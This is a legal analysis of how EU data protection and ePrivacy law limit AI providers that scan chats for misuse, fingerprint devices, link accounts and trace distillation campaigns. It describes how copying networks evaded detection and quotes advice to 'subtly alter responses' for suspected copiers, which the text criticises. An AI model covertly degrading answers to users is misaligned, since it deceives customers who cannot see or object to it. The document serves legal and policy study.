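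On these conditions, the company can probably scan every chat automatically for phishing and let trained staff read the flagged ones. It could not justify letting staff browse unflagged chats on a hunch. This conclusion is less certain than the fraud decisions suggest, because they concerned shops, trial subscriptions and visitors to an auction site, and none of those businesses held private conversations.

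Scanning is harder to justify when the provider searches a business customer's traffic for its own purposes. If a bank runs its assistant on the provider's model, the bank's customers may never have heard of the provider. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, summarizing Opinion 28/2024, notes that processing may be more or less intrusive depending on whether the controller has a direct relationship with the people concerned. The provider could leave the scanning to the bank, or ask the bank to tell customers plainly that another company checks their messages for abuse.

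### Does the AI Act oblige providers to monitor?

If a law required providers to scan, they could rely on legal obligation as their legal basis instead. They would then not need to do their own balancing test, and users could not object to the scanning under Article 21 GDPR, which does not apply to processing based on a legal obligation.

The best candidate is Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives examples of how to do this, including monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs to mitigate risks, and privacy-preserving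 logging to monitor a model after release.

The argument for treating scanning as a legal obligation begins with Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding and which the Commission can enforce with fines. Some risks appear only in use, and a provider cannot mitigate or report risks it cannot detect. Recital 45 GDPR also accepts that one law may be a sufficient basis for several processing operations, so the Act need not describe each classifier.

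There are good arguments on the other side:

- Article 55 requires a result and never mentions reading users' conversations. A provider may be able to achieve the result by removing dangerous material from the training data or restricting access to the model.
- The code is voluntary, and monitoring is one option on its lists.
- Recital 63 of the AI Act states that the Act does not itself provide a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically says so. The recital mainly discusses high-risk systems, but this sentence refers to the whole regulation.
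- Systemic risks are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. Forty accounts writing phishing emails hardly qualify, so even a generous reading of Article 55 would not cover much of what providers scan for.

The second set of arguments is stronger. For fraud detection, the EDPB accepts the legal obligation basis only for operations that the law specifically requires, and Article 55 is too general to meet that condition. The Article 55 duty can still help a provider within the legitimate interests test. The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the French data protection authority's guidance on developing AI, allows a company to count the usefulness of its processing for complying with other laws. Its example is a large platform that builds an AI system to meet its content-moderation duties under the Digital Services Act. By the same logic, a provider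 that scans for biological weapons could cite Article 55 as a reason to give its interest heavy weight.

### Health, politics and other sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal, among other things, a person's health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of them. To process such data, a provider needs both a basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

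Under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, this prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. That item can concern the user or someone else. The EDPB adds that data count as sensitive if anyone could objectively infer sensitive information from them, even if the company does not intend to and the inference would be wrong. A large chatbot service receives such data every day, often in the middle of a conversation about something else.

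The exceptions help very little. Explicit consent has all the weaknesses of ordinary consent. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" does not cover private chats. The exception for legal claims could cover evidence about the phishing accounts once a dispute is expected, but not a search of everyone's conversations. The vital interests exception applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. EU or national law can authorise processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but a provider would have to find such a law in each country and show that it covers scanning chats.

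Providers therefore have to argue that a phishing scan does not count as processing sensitive data. The EDPB gave this argument some support in its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance, where it said that footage of a person in a wheelchair is not automatically health data and that it matters whether the operator uses the footage to deduce something sensitive. Providers can also argue that if one mention of an illness brought a whole set of chats under Article 9, they would need an exception merely to reply, not just to scan. However, the video guidelines predate the Meta judgment, and the EDPB said in its later draft that intention is irrelevant.

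Neither side has a decisive argument, and this is the weakest point in the legal case for scanning every chat. The risk depends heavily on what the classifier looks for. A phishing detector can ignore mentions of a user's depression, but a detector for suicidal users is designed to infer something about their health, and one for extremist propaganda will often infer political opinions. The latter two clearly process sensitive data, and a provider that runs them without explicit consent or a specific law that permits it takes a much greater legal risk, even though they may save lives.

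### Suspected crimes

Article 10 covers personal data "relating to criminal convictions and offences". A company may process such data only under the control of an official authority or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. As with sensitive data, a legitimate interest is not enough on its own.

It is unclear whether this rule covers a company's own suspicion. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case about search engine links, the CJEU held that the rule covers information about a criminal investigation or trial even if the person was never convicted. That case concerned official proceedings, and a provider could argue that an internal flag is only an unproven hypothesis about a breach of its terms. The counterargument is that "this account is committing bank fraud" describes an offence whoever writes it, and may do more damage because no court has examined it.

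If Article 10 applies, national law determines what a company may do. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR, for example, lets a company protect its interests by processing data about offences that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, against it or its staff. This would help if the three payment cards were stolen and the company lost money. It fits the phishing emails badly, because their victims are neither the company nor its staff.

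A provider can reduce its legal exposure by recording what an account did instead of labelling its user. A note that an account generated 300 emails imitating a bank's login page is factual and supports closing the account under the terms of service. Labelling the user a "fraudster" adds an accusation that the company does not need. A sufficiently detailed note still reveals an offence, but factual wording keeps conclusions about guilt out of the file until somebody has a legal reason to draw them.

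### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Council's negotiating position would add an Article 88 bis on AI to the GDPR. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article would allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The balancing test would still apply. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

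The word "operate" could cover safety monitoring in two ways. Checking prompts for abuse is arguably part of running a chatbot responsibly, and the classifier that does the checking is usually an AI system itself. A narrower reading would cover producing the chatbot's answers but not investigating its customers. Under either reading, the provider would still have to show that the scanning is necessary and proportionate, so the difference matters less than it seems. Although noyb's *AI* (2026) criticised the Council's text for creating "massive loopholes for AI", the text seems to add little for misuse scanning, which can already rely on legitimate interests.

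The right to object needs careful drafting. Article 21 currently allows a company to continue processing despite an objection if it shows compelling legitimate grounds, and stopping an active fraud should usually qualify. The Commission's original proposal would have given people an unconditional right to object to AI processing based on legitimate interests. Applied to safety monitoring, that right would have let phishers opt out, the same problem that makes consent unsuitable.

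The position would not resolve the problem with Article 9 either. As Cornelißen describes it, the new exception covers sensitive data that incidentally remain in training data. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This suits a developer who unintentionally collected medical details from the web. But a provider that scans live conversations knows its users will mention their health, so it would still need another exception or a court willing to read Article 9 narrowly.

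## When does the ePrivacy Directive require consent?

A company can satisfy the GDPR and still break the ePrivacy Directive, which has no legitimate interests exception. A company trying to catch phishers therefore needs users' consent unless a narrow exception applies, and phishers will refuse. The device rule in Article 5(3) mostly affects fingerprinting. The confidentiality rule in Article 5(1) matters when an AI assistant takes part in conversations between people.

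### What counts as reading a device?

Under Article 5(3), a company may store information on a user's device, or access information already there, only if the user consents after receiving clear information. The Directive exempts storage and access for the sole purpose of transmitting a communication over a network, or when strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested. Article 5(3) covers the storage or access itself, and the GDPR governs what the company then does with the data, so a company that fingerprints devices has to satisfy both laws.

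The main guidance on the rule's reach is the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023). The board published a draft in November 2023 and a final version in October 2024, with only limited differences between them, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB's final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) 'cookie rule' Guidelines* (2024). The board reads the key terms broadly:

- Terminal equipment is any device that a person connects to a public network to send, process or receive information, such as a phone, a laptop or a connected car. The user may own it, rent it or share it. A device that only passes communications on without modifying them does not count.
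- Information need not be personal data, and it doesn't matter who put it there. A serial number set by the manufacturer counts, and so does a reading from a sensor.
- Storing means placing information on any storage medium in the device for any length of time, even in working memory.
- Gaining access means taking active steps to obtain information from the device, usually by sending it instructions. Storage is not a precondition, so a company can break the rule by reading something that another party stored.

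The guidelines cover only when the rule applies. They leave open when an exemption removes the need for consent.

### Which tracing techniques does the rule cover?

Cookies are the simplest case. A website has the browser save a short text and send it back on later visits, which is both storage and access. If the company in the phishing case left a cookie in every banned user's browser to recognise them later, Article 5(3) would apply as it does to an advertising cookie.

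A fingerprinting script reads information from the device, even if it stores nothing there. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, concluded in its Opinion 9/2014 that fingerprinting falls under the rule even if the company did not put the information it reads on the device. The EDPB reached the same conclusion about JavaScript code that tells a browser to send information back. An app may use information freely inside the device, but the rule can apply as soon as "any derivation of this information" travels over the network. A script that computes the fingerprint on the device and sends only a hash, or only a label marking the visitor as a probable bot, has therefore still gained access.

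Similarly, a company gains access when its app asks a phone's operating system for an identifier and sends it to the company. The EDPB also counts it as access when software that a company distributes contacts the company's servers by itself. This could affect AI companies that publish code libraries for developers. If a library reports the developer's operating system with every request, the company has arguably instructed the device to reveal it. Businesses have the same protection as individuals, so it makes no difference whether the developer works for a company.

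IP addresses are more controversial, because every server needs the sender's address to reply. The EDPB considered advertising systems that track people by IP address alone and concluded that Article 5(3) could apply if the address comes from the user's equipment. In its view, a static address from a home router qualifies, while an address that an internet provider shares among many subscribers may not. A company that cannot rule out that an address comes from a user's device has to comply with Article 5(3). The company in the phishing case may know that the 40 accounts connect through a hosting service, but most of its customers connect from homes and phones.

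There are good arguments against this reading:

- The EDPB defines access as taking active steps, and a server that receives an address has taken none. The EDPB replies that one party can give the instruction and another receive the information, but on that view almost any internet traffic could qualify.
- It is not obvious that a home router is the user's equipment. Traficom (2024), the Finnish communications regulator, advised the board to rely on the network termination point, the physical point at which a user connects to the public network. Depending on where that point lies, the router belongs to the operator's network.
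- In *Breyer*, the EU Court of Justice accepted that a website operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping visitors' IP addresses to keep the site working. Such an interest would be worth little if the operator needed consent anyway. However, nobody had asked the Court about the ePrivacy Directive.

The same disagreement extends to the headers that a browser sends automatically, which include its version and preferred language. The EDPB wrote that "abuse of those mechanisms", for example for fingerprinting, can bring them under the rule. Germany's data protection authorities have taken the opposite view in their joint guidance. They say a website does not access the device when it receives information that the browser sends inevitably or because of its settings, but does when a script actively reads information from the device. activeMind.legal's *Reach measurement with or without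 consent?* reports that the authorities updated their guidance after the EDPB's guidelines and appear to have kept this position.

The German view fits the wording of the Directive better. It also gives companies a workable test, which is whether they asked the device for anything. Modern browsers send only general information in their default headers, but a server can request more, such as the exact device model. Under the German view, the rule would cover requesting the extra information but not logging the default headers. Lawyers have also criticised the EDPB's approach. LexisNexis calls it "extremely expansive", and Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns of unintended consequences. Still, a company that fingerprints requests without consent takes a real risk outside Germany.

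Analysing prompts already on the server is much less likely to require consent. On the EDPB's reading, a web page that sends a prompt takes information from the user's device, because the text sits briefly in the device's memory. But the user has asked for an answer, and the company cannot give one without the prompt, so the second exemption applies. Searching the stored prompts for phishing later involves no further contact with the device, so only the GDPR applies. A strict regulator could object that the company collected the prompts for two purposes and that only one was exempt. The Working Party took the view that a cookie with several purposes is exempt only if each purpose is. The analogy with cookies is weak, because the company would receive the same prompts even if it never searched them.

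The EDPB did not address whether user-level watermarks require consent. It treats a tracking link as storage on the device because the user's software saves a copy of the link, which contains an identifier. An AI-generated image with a hidden account code also places an identifier on the user's device. The user asked for the image but not for the code, so the exemption for requested services does not clearly cover the code. But the code is part of a file the user chose to download, and the company never reads it back from the device. It finds the code only in copies that somebody has published or sent on. The company would therefore have a reasonable defence, though the EDPB's broad reading of storage leaves some doubt.

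### Can abuse prevention be strictly necessary?

If the rule applies, a company that doesn't ask for consent must show that reading the device is strictly necessary for the service the user requested. Under the Working Party's Opinion 04/2012 on cookies, the user must have done something to request a clearly defined service, and the service must not work without the cookie. The Working Party judged necessity from the user's point of view, so a cookie that is only useful or profitable for the provider does not qualify.

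The Working Party accepted that a website may use cookies without consent to detect repeated failed logins, because these cookies protect the service that the user asked for. The exemption does not cover cookies that protect other websites or services. The Working Party also required consent for cookies that detect click fraud (false clicks on advertisements), because this detection is not part of the service that the user asked for. Its 2014 opinion applied the same approach to device fingerprints that protect the user's own security.

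France's data protection authority, the CNIL, follows a similar line. Its cookie guidelines exempt trackers that secure a login, for example by limiting automated or unexpected access attempts. Two of its decisions show how little room this leaves:

- In December 2022 the CNIL fined Microsoft €60 million over its search engine Bing. One of the breaches was that Bing placed a cookie on visitors' devices without consent, and one of the cookie's purposes was to combat advertising fraud. The GDPR usually lets a company deal mainly with the regulator where it has its main EU office, but this system does not cover the ePrivacy Directive. The CNIL could therefore fine Microsoft's Irish subsidiary itself.
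- In March 2023 it fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000, partly for using Google's reCAPTCHA when customers created an account or logged in. This tool collects information about a visitor's hardware and software to distinguish people from bots, and sends it to Google for analysis. Cityscoot had not asked for consent.

Many AI companies also place a bot check from an outside supplier on their login page. The Cityscoot decision suggests that they should at least make sure the supplier uses the data only to secure that login.

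The best argument for a wider exemption from consent is that users want a service that works. If thousands of bots flood a chatbot, honest customers get slow answers or none, and a device check may be the only way to keep it running. The GDPR also requires companies to secure the data they hold, and it would be strange if another law forbade the means of doing so. This argument is convincing when the attack threatens the service or its users' accounts.

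The strict necessity argument is much less convincing for the phishing case. The 40 accounts do not slow the chatbot or endanger other customers' data, and the victims receive the emails outside the service. The chatbot works without a device check, both for the phishers and for the honest customers whose devices the company would also have to read. If a court reasoned that a user who requests a chatbot implicitly requests one that does not assist criminals, almost any measure in the public interest would be "strictly necessary", and the exemption would become the general balancing test that legislators left out.

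Whether a company needs consent depends on why it reads the device. It can probably compare a device with earlier logins without consent to warn a customer that someone else may be using the account. It has a fair case for checking devices without consent during a bot attack. It probably needs consent to recognise a banned user who opens a new account, and almost certainly needs it to find out whether the same laptop runs 40 phishing accounts. It also cannot reuse device fingerprints collected for login security to link accounts, because the linking would need its own justification.

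Legitimate interests under the GDPR cannot replace consent under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. A German authority let an auction site probe visitors' computers for signs of remote control, but it decided the case in the GDPR's cooperation procedure, so its decision does not change when Article 5(3) requires consent.

### Would the Digital Omnibus exempt security checks?

The Commission's proposal would have moved the device rule into the GDPR wherever reading information from a device leads to processing an individual's personal data. A new Article 88a would have listed purposes that need no consent, including maintaining or restoring the security of a service the user requested, or of the device used for it. This would have gone further than the Working Party's opinions, because a company could have relied on security as a separate ground without showing that the service fails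 without the security check.

National governments supported the security exemption but wanted narrower wording. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) digital rules* (2026) collects their comments from March. Czechia asked for the exemption to "definitely be further specified", and Germany supported it if it covered only what is strictly necessary. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had recommended the same limit.

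In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the Council presidency, announced an additional exemption for preventing fraud, "with specific safeguards". This would have been the most useful change so far for a company in the phishing case. But Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, and the governments postponed their agreement, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

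The position that governments agreed on 21 October leaves the rule in the ePrivacy Directive and rewrites Article 5(3). Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, names the six purposes:

- transmission over a network
- services the user asked for
- a website's own audience counts
- audience measurement for media
- technical security
- measuring advertisements matched to the content of a page

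Fraud prevention is no longer a separate item. It could still fall under technical security, but that item appears to cover only the security of the user's own device, so it would not help the company much in the phishing case.

The conditions are also stricter than in the Commission's proposal. The Commission would have allowed access to the extent "necessary" for a listed purpose. The governments want access to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" that purpose, and the exemption would cover later processing of personal data only "for the same purpose". Rijo reads this as ruling out any reuse. If Rijo is right, the change could leave companies that analyse prompts worse off, because they obtain the prompts under the exemption for requested services and then search them for misuse. A more natural reading is that the exemption authorises later processing for the same purpose,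 and any other use needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. Legislators could clarify this with one sentence in the preamble.

Civil society groups object to the security exemption for a different reason. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy*, which concerns the Commission's version, argues that companies regularly use security allowances to get around tracking rules, citing fraud and abuse prevention to justify fingerprints, permanent identifiers and long-lived logs. A regulator can see that a script reads a device's fonts but cannot see from outside whether the company uses the result for security or advertising. EDRi therefore wants the law itself to set technical limits, including identifiers that change regularly, short retention, a proportionality test and a ban on fingerprinting under the exemption. In June 2026 a group of organisations including Bits of Freedom went further in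 a letter published by Check My Ads (2026), urging governments to reject any additional deregulation.

EDRi is right that the stated purpose is hard to verify, and the governments' ban on other uses would not make it easier. But some of EDRi's limits would make the exemption useless for tracing. A company cannot recognise a banned user months later if the identifier changes every week, and once a user deletes their cookies, it cannot recognise the device without some kind of fingerprint. The choice is therefore between an exemption that regulators can check and one that lets companies trace determined abusers. An independent audit of how companies use security data might achieve some of both, although the groups have good reason to ask who would pay for it.

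Industry associations want to abolish the separate device rule. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) proposes to bring all device data under the GDPR's legal bases, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests for device fingerprinting. Fingerprinting would then face the same balancing test as scanning prompts. That would be more consistent, since prompts usually reveal far more about a person than a list of fonts does. The counterargument is that a device contains much more than any single company needs, so the law should prevent intrusions rather than weigh them up afterwards. Parliament may change the text in either direction. Its political groups were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

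### Is a chat with a model a confidential communication?

Article 5(1) bans monitoring other people's messages without their consent. It most likely does not cover conversations with a chatbot. If it did, the legitimate interests argument for scanning prompts would fail.

The rule protects messages sent over public networks and publicly available electronic communications services. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that Gmail was not such a service. Since 21 December 2020, however, the category has included messaging apps, internet calls and web-based email, according to the preamble in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). Under EU telecoms law these are interpersonal communications services, which let a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it.

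A company can scan its chatbot's conversations without breaking Article 5(1), because a person who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form is not exchanging information with another person. The chatbot could be seen as answering on the company's behalf, and the preamble to the telecoms law does include communications between a company and an individual. But the company would then be the recipient of the prompts, and a recipient does not intercept a message by reading it. The GDPR sets the limits on the company's scanning. Outsiders, such as the user's internet provider, still may not monitor the connection.

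The situation is less clear when the user thinks she is writing to someone other than the AI company. A customer of the bank in the earlier example writes to the bank, which passes her message to the AI company's model. If the AI company searches these messages for its own purposes, it looks more like an outsider to the conversation. The best answer is that a chat window on a bank's website is only a minor feature of a banking service, and EU telecoms law excludes such features from its definition of a communications service. That answer would not work for an assistant built into an email service, where the messages come from people who never chose the AI company.

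The answer changes when other people take part in the conversation. The table applies the definition to common arrangements. No court has ruled on any of these arrangements, so the entries are predictions.

| Arrangement | What Article 5(1) probably permits without consent |
|---|---|
| A person uses a chatbot on the AI company's own website | The AI company may scan the whole chat |
| A person writes to the AI company's account in another company's messaging app | The AI company may scan what it receives; the messaging company may not scan it |
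| A messaging company offers its own assistant as a contact | The messaging company may scan messages to the assistant, but not messages to other people |
| Someone adds an assistant to a group chat | The AI company may scan messages addressed to the assistant, but not the rest |
| Several people share a conversation inside a chatbot app | The AI company may scan requests to the model, but not messages that the people write to each other |

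The last arrangement is the most awkward for AI companies. ChatGPT, for example, added group chats in November 2025. A company that adds group chats may become a messaging service for that part of its app. It could argue that group chat is a minor addition to the chatbot, but this becomes less plausible the more people use it to talk to each other. If the company did count as a messaging service in the phishing case, it could scan a request for a fake bank email, but not the messages in which two gang members discuss whom to send it to.

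In a group chat, the person who adds an AI assistant cannot consent for everyone else, because Article 5(1) requires the consent of "the users concerned". People who write in a group always risk that a member will pass their messages on, for example by copying one into a chatbot. An AI company might argue that an assistant poses the same risk, but an assistant reads everything from the day it joins, including messages from people who have forgotten it is there. An app can avoid most of the problem by sending the assistant only the messages addressed to it.

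Messaging services have a little room to fight abuse without consent. The Working Party accepted in 2006 that email providers may filter viruses and spam, because the Directive also obliges them to keep their services secure, but it did not accept searches for other kinds of content. Messaging services may also use billing data to detect fraud, which here means using the service without paying, according to the Directive's preamble. The telecoms associations GSMA and Connect Europe (2026) argue that the rules are outdated, hold back tools such as anti-spam filters and cannot accommodate "AI-driven communications models". The Omnibus would not loosen these limits, because the Commission did not change the rules on the secrecy of communications, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

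### The exception for child sexual abuse material

Article 5(1) restricts even searches of private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Some messaging and email services had been doing these searches voluntarily, relying on the GDPR, but that was no longer enough once Article 5(1) began to apply to them in December 2020. The EU therefore adopted Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exception from Article 5(1) and from the Directive's rule on traffic data. Since those searches needed special legislation, a messaging service cannot scan private messages for phishing just because it considers the purpose important.

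The regulation expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament and the Council failed to agree on an extension. For several months, messaging services that kept searching messages had no EU exception to rely on, although national law could still authorise the searches. Parliament had insisted on judicial review but later accepted that it would be hard to impose, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. On 9 July 2026, Parliament voted for a new regulation that does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

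Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse* reports that the Council then approved the new exception, which is valid until 8 April 2028. At that stage, the Council can adopt a law only by accepting all of Parliament's amendments, so the approved exception must include the exclusion of encrypted messages. The EU is still negotiating a permanent law that the Commission proposed in 2022.

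The text that Parliament adopted, published by the Council of the EU, limits the exception in several ways:

- A service may search only for child sexual abuse material and for attempts to groom children, and the exception does not cover audio communications.
- It must use the least intrusive technology available. A program that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about.
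- It must assess the risks and consult its data protection authority before it begins.
- A person must confirm a suspicion before the service reports grooming or an image that nobody has previously identified as abuse.
- It must tell users that it relies on the exception, give them a way to complain and publish yearly figures, including its error rates.

The condition for text would be hard for an AI company to meet. A simple program can look for risk factors such as a large age difference between the people writing, but a language model classifies messages by processing their meaning, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that it deduces the substance of the conversation.

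A company that offers only one-to-one conversations with a model probably doesn't need the exception, because Article 5(1) does not apply to it. Under the GDPR, it can search prompts for attempts to generate abuse images, subject to the special rules on sensitive data and suspected crimes. A company with a group chat feature may need the exception for messages between members. It would then have to run two systems in the same app, one to check requests to the model for all serious misuse and another to check messages between people only for child sexual abuse.

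## May a provider link accounts and share suspects with other companies?

A provider that has lawfully scanned the phishing accounts' prompts still does not know whether the accounts belong to 40 people or one. It can usually rely on legitimate interests to link the accounts and find out, as long as it treats the link as only a suspicion. It can tell other companies how the attack works, but it has much less freedom to tell them who the suspects are.

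### How weak signals add up

The signals that link accounts, such as shared cards and IP addresses, can each have an innocent explanation. Colleagues may start work at the same hour, and strangers may copy the same prompt template from an online tutorial. The signals are much stronger evidence together, because one innocent explanation rarely accounts for all of them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the odds that two random accounts have the same operator are 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose also that accounts with the same operator are 5,000 times more likely than unrelated accounts to share a card, 500 times more likely to use the same unusual template and 50 times more likely to send requests in sync. A shared card alone raises the odds only to 1 to 200, so the company would still almost certainly be wrong to assume a common operator. All three signals together raise the odds to 125 to 1 in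 favour.

The multiplication works only if the signals are independent, and often they aren't. Relatives who share a card also share an address and go online in the evening. A reseller's customers may share every signal, because the reseller pays with its own cards, sends all requests through its own servers and may wrap each prompt in the same instructions. Linkage can then show that one business runs the accounts without showing that one person wrote the prompts.

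### The campaigns to copy Claude

Anthropic used these signals in its February 2026 case against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to spread the load and avoid detection. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the coordination harder to see. MiniMax's campaign had over 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic compared their timing with MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

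Anthropic also linked some accounts to individual employees through request metadata and public profiles, but it published no names. It shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The accused labs had not responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the announcement. China's commerce ministry later called similar accusations by US agencies "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions about individuals because its announcement does not include the underlying metadata.

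The copying continued on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. One group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections. Each tactic weakens a signal used to link accounts, so a company that wants to keep finding such networks has to collect more data or combine it more aggressively.

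Anthropic has not said that any of the people it traced were in the EU. If some were, the GDPR would probably have applied, because the tracing monitored their behaviour there. The rest of this paragraph is analysis, not a ruling. It would not matter what nationality the researchers were or that they were working for an employer. Anthropic could rely on its commercial interest in protecting its model, but it would have to show that each step was necessary. Looking at someone's public profile may be necessary to find out which lab is behind an account. Once Anthropic knows the lab, it can ban the accounts and complain to the company without the researcher's name, so it would need another reason to keep the name, such as a planned lawsuit.

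### Can billing data become evidence?

A customer hands over a card number to pay for a subscription. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, the company may use it for something else only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context in which the company collected the data
- the sensitivity of the data
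- the consequences for the person
- safeguards such as pseudonymisation

In *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022), the EU Court of Justice applied this test to a Hungarian internet provider that had copied subscribers' data into a test database while fixing a fault. The court looked for a concrete and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one, and asked whether subscribers could have expected the new use. Repairing the system that served those subscribers met the test more easily than an unrelated project would have.

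In the phishing case, checking whether one card pays for many accounts is close to the original purpose, since any business that takes cards looks for payment fraud and most customers would expect it. Using the cardholder's name and billing address to research their employer is further from that purpose, and the consequences are more serious. The company can also reduce the intrusion by comparing codes instead of card numbers. Payment processors commonly give merchants a code that stays the same whenever the same card is used, and these codes are enough to find the three cards behind the 40 accounts.

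The company can avoid most of this dispute by telling customers at sign-up that it uses payment and connection data to detect fraud and breaches of its terms. The investigation is then one of the purposes for which the data was collected. The investigation still needs its own legal basis, and the notice must be specific, so "improving our services" would not cover it. Even with such a notice, the company could not add data from its other services without passing the strict test in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, or reuse device fingerprints without the consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires.

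Linkage software usually also profiles people, which under the GDPR means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of them, such as their behaviour or reliability. Profiling is lawful, but people can object to it, as they can to scanning. The company will usually also need to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before it starts. EU regulators' guidance generally expects one when at least two of nine risk factors are present, and linkage involves two of them, scoring people and matching datasets.

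### Innocent users behind one address

The tactics attackers use to hide also bring innocent people into the investigation. Someone whose home connection serves as a residential proxy may not know that an app on their phone is renting it out. Attackers also use stolen cards and stolen API keys, the passwords software uses to access a model. If the three cards in the phishing case were stolen, a report naming their owners as suspects would accuse victims.

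Resellers cause a different kind of mistake. Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had written the application. An investigator who assumed the account had a single user would have linked the other customers to the virus research.

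Prompts do not always show whether someone is trying to copy a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, describes the usual copying techniques and notes that each has benign uses. Developers who test software, for instance, routinely ask a model to explain its grading. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says its safeguards could block benign requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. That figure covers only blocked requests. Wrongly linking accounts does more lasting damage because the link stays in someone's file.

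The GDPR's accuracy principle allows a company to record suspicions if it labels them as suspicions. A file might state that two accounts share a card and a template, with the date and level of confidence, rather than that one person owns both. A user who disputes the link can demand that the company restrict its use of the data while it checks. More serious consequences should require stronger evidence. A shared card may justify a closer look at two accounts, but it is a poor reason to close both.

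In a joint advisory of September 2026 on Chinese copying campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, so that the copied data is worth less. This makes sense against a determined attacker, who learns from every open refusal, but a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it and could not object. The Lithuanian marketplace that secretly hid users' posts lost on this point, so a company with EU customers is legally safer if it refuses suspected copiers openly.

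An investigation can also expose the data of people who never used the provider's service. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed their own users' conversations into Claude. The sessions contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, and many came through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic said the labs' conduct was probably inconsistent with privacy laws. But a provider that discovers such sessions also holds the data, and needs to strip or delete whatever the investigation does not require.

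### What must the company tell the people it traces?

The GDPR requires a company to tell people how it uses their data. Article 13 applies when the company collects the data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Only Article 14 has an exception for cases where notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing.

Request metadata probably falls under Article 13. EU regulators' transparency guidelines treat data that a company collects by observing someone as collected from that person, and the Court of Justice took the same view of footage from ticket inspectors' body cameras in December 2025. The company must explain in advance that it links accounts, why it does so, on what legal basis, and what kinds of recipients may get the results, but it does not have to warn the phishers when it opens an investigation.

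Article 14 covers the public profiles that Anthropic matched to Moonshot's accounts. A company that collects such data must normally tell the person within a month and say where the data came from. Anthropic could delay while notice would let the suspects destroy evidence or move to new accounts, but that reason is much weaker once it has banned the accounts and published its findings. It could also argue that finding and notifying each stranger named in the relayed chats would take disproportionate effort.

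People can also ask for a copy of their data, which would include a label linking their account to others. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), the Court held that a person who asks is entitled to the actual identity of the recipients of their data, unless the company cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If a lab reports a user to its competitors, the user can therefore usually find out which ones.

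### Passports and selfies

A company that cannot tell whether 40 accounts belong to 40 customers or to one can ask each account holder for identification. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring it from some organisations that use its API, the interface through which software calls a model. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. For ChatGPT, OpenAI separately estimates from behaviour which users are minors, and an adult wrongly classified as a minor can submit an identity document and a live selfie. OpenAI then learns only that the person is an adult.

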